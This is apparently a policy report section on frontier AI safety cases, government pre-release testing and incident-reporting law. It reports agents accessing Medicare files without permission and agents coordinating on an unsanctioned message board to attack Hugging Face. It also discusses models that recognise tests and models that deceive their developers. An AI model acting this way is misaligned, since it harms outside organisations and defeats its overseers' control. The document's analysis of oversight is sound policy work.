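Shortly after it paused the training of its most capable models, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The word "continuing" means that runs already under way would need documentation too. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

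OpenAI's technical guidelines follow the kinds of argument above. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos Preview against its written reasoning, which shows why the rule about graders matters. Developers should also have their own models attack the systems that contain a training run, and keep tamper-proof records of the models' activity. They should track how often a model recognises tests and set a level at which this blocks further progress. OpenAI did not specify that level, although it would help determine how much anyone could conclude from a clean test record.

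Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The company should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data for another model, and remove the effects.

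Individual vetoes improve on a majority vote because the head of safety can stop a run even when everyone else wants to continue. But all the reviewers work for the company, and the chief executive can presumably replace them. Mowshowitz would like more veto points, including the board and technical staff, so that the power does not sit at one level of management. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up. This would make the records more useful, since a developer that counts only successful attempts will have a clean record until the safeguards fail. He thinks OpenAI's list would be far ahead of current practice if the company carried it out in full, but he does not believe it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

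The guidelines have a large gap for secret development because they cover only reinforcement learning. A developer would not need a safety case for the earlier stage of training, which already produces weights that a thief could steal, or for letting its staff use the finished model.

OpenAI partly filled that gap for itself in November. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The post does not commit the company to publishing the cases or to letting anyone outside it reject one. It also ties reviews to a change of stage, but a model can stay in internal use for a long time while staff give it new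 tools and permissions. It would be better for safety cases to expire, so that permission to use the model lapsed after, say, three months unless the reviewers accepted an updated case. The triggers that Delaney and colleagues proposed for early reports could bring that date forward.

### Who could reject a case from outside

Neither the three state laws nor Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal would let an official reject a safety case before a company uses a model. The companies assigned review to their own councils and boards. The table in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists Google DeepMind's safety councils, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and, for high-risk cases, Anthropic's board together with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

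On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models cross each agreed capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that at the first threshold developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The whole industry would then have to make safety cases, so a cautious company would not lose ground to its rivals. InfoCom points out that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

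OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to produce those gains, so during the kind of run that OpenAI's September guidelines cover, a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code.

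### Have AI safety cases lost what made them work?

Both founding papers argue for safety cases partly from the record of such cases in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this argument fails if AI researchers use the name without those industries' methods.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that developers start many AI safety cases too late. In established practice, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the rest and record what remains. In many AI safety cases, developers instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout their development. Tests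 such as firing birds into an engine are only one part of the argument.

They give a short example for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Dangerous knowledge enters a model through its training data, which is too large for anyone to filter completely. Training on human feedback teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but imperfectly, so the developer also trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains. That person also has to accept a side effect of training on human feedback, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users. Writing this down lets a reviewer question each decision, including whether the developer should have filtered the data more thoroughly.

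Other criticisms are narrower. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning successful arguments into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that safety cases are meant to provide. They also define catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues at York ask when a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard under that definition, and who decides. A UK AISI paper by Hilton and colleagues implies that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for models of low capability. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse is more likely, because a powerful and opaque system needs a careful organisation around it. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports their view, since it happened while the models were still inside OpenAI.

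The papers they criticise contain part of a reply. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training, and Buhl and colleagues discuss, though briefly, steps across a system's whole life. A defender could add that the comparison with aircraft engines is limited. Engineers can predict much of an engine's behaviour from its design, but nobody can yet work out a model's aims from its training data and settings, so a safety case for AI has to rely more on tests. That is a good reason to test thoroughly, but the safety case should still cover the developer's earlier choices, because a reviewer can examine them even if their effects are uncertain.

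OpenAI's September proposal addresses some of the criticism in practice, because it calls for a safety argument during development. But it has separate guidelines for training and deployment, and the York researchers object to splitting a safety case by stage because a decision in training affects every later stage.

Other critics doubt the method itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues answer that these are faults of badly made cases, which engineers call "paper safety", and that good practice requires developers to keep collecting evidence for as long as the system exists. This is true of the method they recommend, but we don't know how a company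 under commercial pressure will use it. Paper safety can happen even in an established industry. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in 2006, had missed the fatal hazard.

The remaining risk is hard to judge by established rules. British regulators require remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest the same principle for AI, because otherwise any real chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to rule out everything. They write that regulators, users and developers should weigh the cost against the risk and decide together how much risk to tolerate. If the model is secret, however, regulators and users may not know that there is a decision to make.

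### What a secret case loses

If a developer publishes its safety case, people it would never have thought to ask can check the assumptions. A specialist in software security might know that Tern's planted flaws were unusually easy to find. Another laboratory could run the same trials on its own model and discover that the model recognised most of them as tests. Researchers could also reuse a good argument or warn others about a bad one. None of this can happen if only three managers and a board committee read the case. A company as small as SSI might struggle to find even one reviewer who had not worked on the model.

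Outside assessors can restore some of this. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They and three other groups can see unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so they have far better evidence than any reader of a published case. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and their work valuable, but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The public also has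 to trust Apollo's judgement wherever the evidence stays secret.

A developer can also pay someone to argue against its safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Risk cases still seem worth trying for a secret model, because the rivals and academics who would normally criticise the safety case for free don't know the model exists. OpenAI's guidelines include a section for internal dissent, in which staff can describe in advance how a run might go wrong, but an outsider with the same access would have less to lose by being blunt.

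The developer can also publish the structure of the argument and keep the sensitive evidence in the confidential annex. Tern's developer could publish its claims and assumptions almost word for word without revealing a test score or a weakness in its monitoring. A reader who had never used Tern could then ask why the company believes that Tern, which may recognise tests, can't also tell which of its changes a person will read.

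## Briefing governments in confidence

Some of the evidence in a safety case is too dangerous to publish. If the AI model Tern finds a way into the software that runs hospital pumps, its developer needs to tell people who can repair that software, but criminals would also learn about the flaw from a public report. The usual solution is a confidential briefing, in which the developer shows selected officials what its model can do and they agree not to disclose it.

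### The steps of a briefing

Federal review is voluntary in the United States, so the developer normally approaches the government first, probably starting with CAISI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from its parent body, NIST, describes CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. A June 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to design a second channel, with a central role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

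Evaluators from other parts of government can join CAISI's tests. They regularly comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. To see classified material, evaluators need security clearance and a reason to know that information. An engineer at the company who lacks clearance might never learn how her model performed on a classified test.

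Slides give officials only the developer's claims. Test results are more informative, provided the developer includes the test conditions. Access to the model itself is more informative still, because officials can run tests that the developer never thought of. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators can then measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses, which matters because a thief or a malicious employee might well have the same version.

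CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret material, such as an unrepaired flaw in a military system, without giving it to the developer. The developer may be able to watch the tests if the model runs on its computers, but giving the government a copy creates a second set of weights that thieves could steal. Officials can also be careless. In 2025, a government employee accidentally exposed access to dozens of xAI's internal models.

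Someone should also record which version of the model the officials saw. Tern changes every few weeks, so officials briefed on September's version may know little about December's. A useful record would also list the tests, the people present, the findings and anything the officials asked the developer to do. NIST's May 2026 statement on CAISI's work gives only the total number of completed evaluations, which was more than 40 and included some on leading models that were still unreleased.

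After the briefing, officials can warn other agencies, help repair software and advise the developer. This can be a lot of work. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that ministries have been trying to repair them faster. But under a voluntary arrangement, officials can't order a developer to stop using its model.

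### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research.

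The purposes NIST describes are sharing information, encouraging companies to improve their products voluntarily, and giving the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. These purposes can conflict, because an agency that tests models partly to see whether the country is ahead has less reason to recommend a delay than one that tests only for danger.

NIST's statement includes no deadline for developers to offer a model, no minimum testing time and no consequence if a model does badly. The agreements may contain such terms. If they don't, CAISI depends on the developer to decide when a model is ready for inspection.

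### The order of June 2026

Mythos Preview made the administration more interested in reviewing models before release. In April the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials reportedly briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, an early draft of which would have made review mandatory. In May, President Trump abandoned a later draft with a 90-day review period. On 2 June he signed a voluntary version with a 30-day period. Both Tom's Hardware and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* connect the order with concern about Mythos. Neither article describes what Anthropic told officials before it announced the model, or whether officials had tested it by then.

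The text of the order, number 14409, is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

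- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The order explicitly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or any other government approval before a company develops or releases a model. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. It doesn't require the agencies to keep a particular record of each review or to report to Congress.

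"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA access two days before release would still comply with that wording, unless the detailed framework is stricter. The classified tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered. Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, describes covered models more broadly, as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The agencies may intend to apply the order that way, but its text contains no such definition. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model has crossed it.

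Anthropic's partners gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a full 30-day government review would have had to begin on 8 March, 12 days after an early version became available inside the company. A 90-day review would have had to begin on 7 January, before staff had access to that version. If the government had received it on 24 February, the first day it was available internally, and taken the full 90 days, the partners would have waited until 25 May. Defenders would have been without the tool for nearly seven more weeks, but the government would have had much longer to prepare.

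Developers that take part are supposed to get protection for their trade secrets and model weights. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order leaves the details to the agencies. Those details matter to a company about to hand over its most valuable product, and they presumably belong in the framework.

### The unpublished framework

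The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to write the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced they had finished but would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. At a meeting in early August, officials briefed a handful of invited technology companies and told them that the framework would stay private, according to people who spoke to Semafor. The officials also said they planned a public event to promote it. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the text private.

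In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) says that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished, and no public version seems to have appeared since. For most developers, the June order is therefore still the best available guide to the review, though the agencies' actual terms may differ from what it suggests.

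### Washington first, then London

UK AISI also tests models before release by voluntary agreement, and nearly all the models it wants to see belong to American companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the President's office for cybersecurity policy, according to a Politico report cited in Stan (2026), *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

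By then Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and given it only to American organisations. This was the first time that UK AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter quoted by Mint. He added that the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

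The known loss is narrower than the headlines suggested. An American review can come first without excluding a British one, and UK AISI may have received Astra after US agencies finished with it. But a model can reach its first customers within days, so a second tester who has to wait may have little time to examine it before then.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit describes this as a reversal of the American policy. The evidence for a full reversal is thin. Google had already announced Argon on 30 September, and Narayan did not name all the other models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but said that a country relying on someone else's technology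 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

It is sensible for the United States to go first for a short period, because a government wants to repair its own systems before more people can attack them. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software, and while UK AISI waits, the people who protect those systems may not know which flaws to look for. A second laboratory can also catch mistakes in the first one's tests. If the United States insists on going first, it should at least pass urgent findings about shared software to Britain immediately, even if Britain receives the model later.

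### Mandatory review by the NSA

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. Two House committees now have the bill.

As MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review is broader than the one in the June order,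 but it would cover a model that evades its developer's control only if the model also posed one of those dangers.

Each review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying. If the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

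This last rule protects companies from an agency that stalls, but it means the agency needs enough staff to finish reviews on time. Suppose ten developers each release one new model and five substantially modified versions a year. The NSA would have 60 reviews a year, or five a month. It would have about five under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about ten if each took 60. CAISI carried out roughly 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first agreements, or about two a month. The two kinds of review may differ a great deal, but an NSA team working at CAISI's rate would quickly fall behind, and most models would be released by default.

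Congress could reduce this risk by pausing the review period while the NSA waits for a developer to answer a question. Otherwise a company might benefit from replying slowly. The law should also require the NSA to tell the developer, and ideally the public, whether a model passed its review or the review period ended without a decision.

Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He also wants Congress to give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems, enough people to act on new threats. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, with more than $60 million to fill critical positions. Staffing affects how useful the briefings are, because a warning about a vulnerable water system does little good if nobody is free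 to help the utility fix it.

### A model that stays inside

Suppose Tern's developer decides never to sell Tern or share it with partners, but its staff keep using the model and it keeps getting better at hacking. Each arrangement depends on the developer either choosing to approach the government or planning to let someone else use the model.

| Arrangement | When officials get access | What happens with Tern |
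|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | When the developer offers a model, usually before release | CAISI can test Tern if the developer offers it |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before planned release to other trusted partners | The developer may ask whether Tern is covered, but the access period never begins |
| UK AISI agreements | Before deployment, by agreement with the developer | UK AISI can test Tern only if the developer volunteers it |
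| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Before first release, or before deployment of a substantially modified version | No review, unless the law counts use by the developer's own staff as deployment |

The order comes closest to covering Tern, because its framework is supposed to let a developer ask the government about a model that is still under development. But asking is optional, and a company that wants to stay unnoticed has a reason not to. The American AI Security Act would make participation mandatory, but if it defines "deployment" as the three state laws do, as giving outsiders access, a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without a review. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for compulsory testing by CAISI, but that proposal has the same weakness because it also concerns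 testing before release.

Some proposals would involve officials earlier. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers share selected information about internal use with government and plan with it for emergencies. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that developers give notice when they first observe a major new capability. This is easier to turn into a duty to brief, because the triggering event happens whether or not the developer plans a release.

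Under such a duty, the developer might have to tell CAISI and the NSA on the day Tern passes a set score on a hacking test. It would send any unrepaired flaws to the Treasury-led clearinghouse within two days. Cleared officials would test Tern themselves within two weeks and again every three months, or sooner if staff give Tern wider permissions.

An unclassified test should trigger the duty to brief, because a company can't report crossing a threshold it isn't allowed to know. Officials could then use their classified tests to find out how serious the capability is. The law could require the unclassified test at the end of every training run above a set amount of computation, and again after major further training, so that developers can't avoid the duty by not testing.

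Officials would have fewer options than with a model on its way to market, because they could not help choose its partners or ask for a later launch. They could still repair government systems, and ask the developer to protect Tern's weights better or to reduce what Tern can do without approval. A developer that refused would break no rule under any of the four arrangements, unless the new law counted staff use of Tern as deployment. Even so, a government that knows about Tern is much better placed than one that first hears of it after a theft.

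### The price of secrecy

The companies the White House invited to hear about the current American review know the most about it. Stan reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. Semafor found people in the industry worried that such firms won't opt in because they know too little about what they would be joining. This gives large companies a commercial advantage and makes the review less useful for safety, because the government hears most from developers it already talks to. It could easily overlook a secretive laboratory with no product. Compulsory review could favour large companies too. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's support for it is partly commercial, since big firms can most easily afford the process and cheap Chinese models might lose access to the American market.

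Outsiders also can't check how well the review works. A Semafor columnist who partly defends the secrecy concedes that regulators don't approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue under it if officials misuse its secrets, and neither can a member of the public who thinks the review was careless. Secrecy also gives more reason for Kokotajlo's worry that officials who have heard about a project in confidence will protect it from criticism.

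Some critics also fear that a voluntary review will become an unofficial licence. Adam Thierer, of the think tank R Street Institute, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Mondaq's legal commentary says companies may feel they have to take part because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. A Cato Institute analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware thought the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies it dislikes. Anthropic had reason to take that seriously, because shortly before it launched Mythos Preview, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic had sued.

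The September request is some evidence for this fear. Anthropic appears to have done what the White House wanted and kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, though no published rule required it to. But Anthropic has not explained its decision, and OpenAI had let the institute test Astra. Both companies launched new models on 22 September, two days before Politico reported the request. So far we have good evidence that officials can influence who sees a model early, but much less evidence that they can stop an American release without a law.

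The main argument for secrecy is that the tests may produce a detailed account of how a model broke into a system, which would help attackers as much as a list of unrepaired flaws. The Semafor columnist argues that the review is valuable mainly because it gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The test questions must also stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold.

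None of this justifies hiding the procedure. The White House could publish how a developer applies, which agencies take part, how long they have, how they protect model weights and how many reviews they have finished. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these facts, but they would help a small developer decide whether to take part. The columnist's other defence is that the government has little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. That is a reason to publish more, because people who hear only that the government reviewed a model may assume it passed a safety test that doesn't exist.

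Secrecy about findings also creates a risk that flaws will go unrepaired. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as defending American systems, so it has a reason to leave open a flaw it could use against an adversary. If the review is wholly secret, the companies and hospitals that run the vulnerable software can't object. The clearinghouse could publish yearly counts of the flaws developers reported and those software makers had repaired. This would give attackers very little useful information and let Congress ask about the unrepaired flaws.

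## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

A developer chooses when to brief officials, and a scheduled report may not be due until weeks after something goes wrong. Until then, officials learn of problems at a secretive developer mainly from incident reports, which the law may require within days, or from employees who go to the authorities. California depends heavily on both. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Media reports are little help when a model is secret, because journalists don't know it exists.

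### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words, which appear in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
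- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even a frontier developer with no revenue has to report incidents, but the first three kinds of event are reportable only after someone has been harmed. If a thief copied the weights of Tern, the invented model from earlier sections, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state until it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

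The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much broader. It requires developers that sign it to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger the duty to report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
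|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| **Clock starts when the developer** | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
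| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| **Stolen weights, nobody hurt** | No report | No report | 5 days |

The 24-hour rule in the two state laws is weaker than it looks because it applies only when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most events don't qualify as critical safety incidents until they have hurt someone. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's legislators had also wanted developers to report threats they believed were imminent. The final act requires a report only if the developer reasonably believes an incident has already occurred.

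The state forms cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer may correct its report later but doesn't have to. Under the EU Code, the first report must also describe the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks and files a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

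### Training and internal testing

All three regimes can cover events inside the company. The state forms include questions about internal use, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development and storage. A finding at the start of SB 53 describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but given the plain wording of the duty, that phrase would be a weak argument for not reporting internal incidents.

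A developer has a stronger objection to reporting incidents early in a training run. Both states' laws cover a developer as soon as it starts a large enough run, but they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model misbehaves after 4 × 10^25 operations, its developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet, so there is no incident to report.

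Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count either. This exception makes sense because developers would otherwise have to report every successful honeypot test, which would give them a reason to run fewer. It covers only tests of deception, so it would not apply if Tern deceived its developer during an ordinary coding test.

Signatories of the EU Code promise to track and report serious incidents along "the entire model lifecycle", which includes training. As discussed earlier, it is unclear whether the Act itself covers a model that never goes on sale. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes that the draft covers only high-risk AI systems and leaves out the separate duty on general-purpose models.

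### Three episodes from 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, including one for internal use only, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

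The next table shows when a report on each event would have been due if the event had met the legal definition. New York's act is not yet in force, so its column is hypothetical.

| Event | When the developer knew | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare files | 1 to 31 August | 4 August to 3 September | 6 August to 5 September | 16 August to 15 September |
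| Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
| Three organisations | 1 April to 30 July | 4 April to 2 August | 6 April to 4 August | 16 April to 14 August |

OpenAI's notice about the Medicare files would have missed New York's deadline by 7 to 37 days and the EU's by 5 to 35 days. It would have met California's deadline only if the company first learned of the access on or after 26 August. These comparisons treat the message to Canberra as the required report, although none of the three regimes requires a developer to tell the victim. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require that.

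The date of OpenAI's first notice to a regulator about the Hugging Face incident doesn't seem to be public. OpenAI and outside investigators published their full reports on 26 August, 37 days after the discovery. OpenAI could have sent a confidential notice long before then, so the 37-day gap doesn't show that it missed a deadline.

The earliest breach was in April, 91 to 120 days before Anthropic's disclosure about the three organisations. If this was its first notice to anyone, Anthropic would have met New York's deadline only if it discovered the breaches on or after 27 July. The earliest discovery date that would have met the deadline is 25 July for the EU and 15 July for California.

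But the state deadlines probably didn't apply to the incidents involving the Medicare files or the three organisations. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category could cover them. Opening a file without permission doesn't by itself deceive the developer. If Anthropic's models mistook the real organisations for test targets, they weren't deceiving Anthropic.

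The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A regulator could call this a deceptive way around the company's controls. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because the test was of hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that its agents got past a barrier without misleading anyone, and that one break-in doesn't demonstrate a *materially increased* catastrophic risk, a phrase the law doesn't define. Reporting an event like this would still be sensible, but a company that didn't report it would have a respectable legal defence.

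The EU Code fits all three episodes much better because it explicitly lists cyberattacks. It remains unclear whether each breach was "serious" and whether the duty covers harm outside Europe or models not on the European market.

None of these reporting deadlines starts until the developer knows something about the incident, so no deadline was running during the 44 to 74 days that the Medicare access went unnoticed. A developer that rarely reads its logs therefore gets more time than a careful one. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's view that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten, so companies need to record them continuously before anything serious happens. A law could also limit the delay before detection, for example by requiring a weekly search of the logs of every agent with internet access.

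### What California has received

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. It doesn't have to until 1 January 2027, when its first annual summary is due. That summary will combine the incidents and omit the companies' names. The Attorney General must start a similar annual summary of whistleblowers' reports on the same date, and New York's first incident summary is due a year later.

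The public can't request the reports themselves, and CalMatters (2025) explains that even legislators and the governor may get redacted copies. If developers read the definition of a critical safety incident narrowly, California's first summary could accurately list none for a year in which AI agents broke into several outside organisations.

### Near misses and the fear of too many reports

The EU Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Even in Europe, near misses don't need separate reports. Developers include data on them only when they appear connected to a serious incident and came up during "post-market monitoring", which begins when a model goes on sale. The provision therefore doesn't cover near misses involving unreleased models.

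The case for collecting incident reports is that serious accidents rarely come without warning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems, and adds that audits before release won't prevent them all. The timing of events in 2026 gives the case for reporting some support. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare access the day it happened, even California's slow timetable would have required a report by 3 July, eight days before the attack on Hugging Face began. We can't know whether a warning would have prevented the attack, but it would have given OpenAI and officials a reason to check what the company's other agents could reach.

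The opposing worry is that a regulator would receive more reports than it could read. California's office must review every incident report from a developer, though it need not review those from the public. Suppose ten developers each give their models ten million tasks a month, and one task in 100,000 ends in a blocked attempt to break a rule. The office would then receive 1,000 reports a month, most of them about trivial events. At two hours each, reviewing them would take about a dozen full-time officials.

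California and New York should require an individual report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or its weights leave the company, whether or not anyone is hurt. The three episodes of 2026 affected five outside organisations, and any regulator could handle a handful of reports like those. The EU Code already lets a developer combine similar serious incidents in one report if they occur close together.

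Developers could include counts of blocked attempts, with a few examples, in the quarterly internal-use report, alongside the misbehaviour that Delaney and colleagues want it to cover. The regulator would also need to know how well the monitoring works, because a developer that catches nine in ten attempts will report more than one that catches two in ten, but may still be safer.

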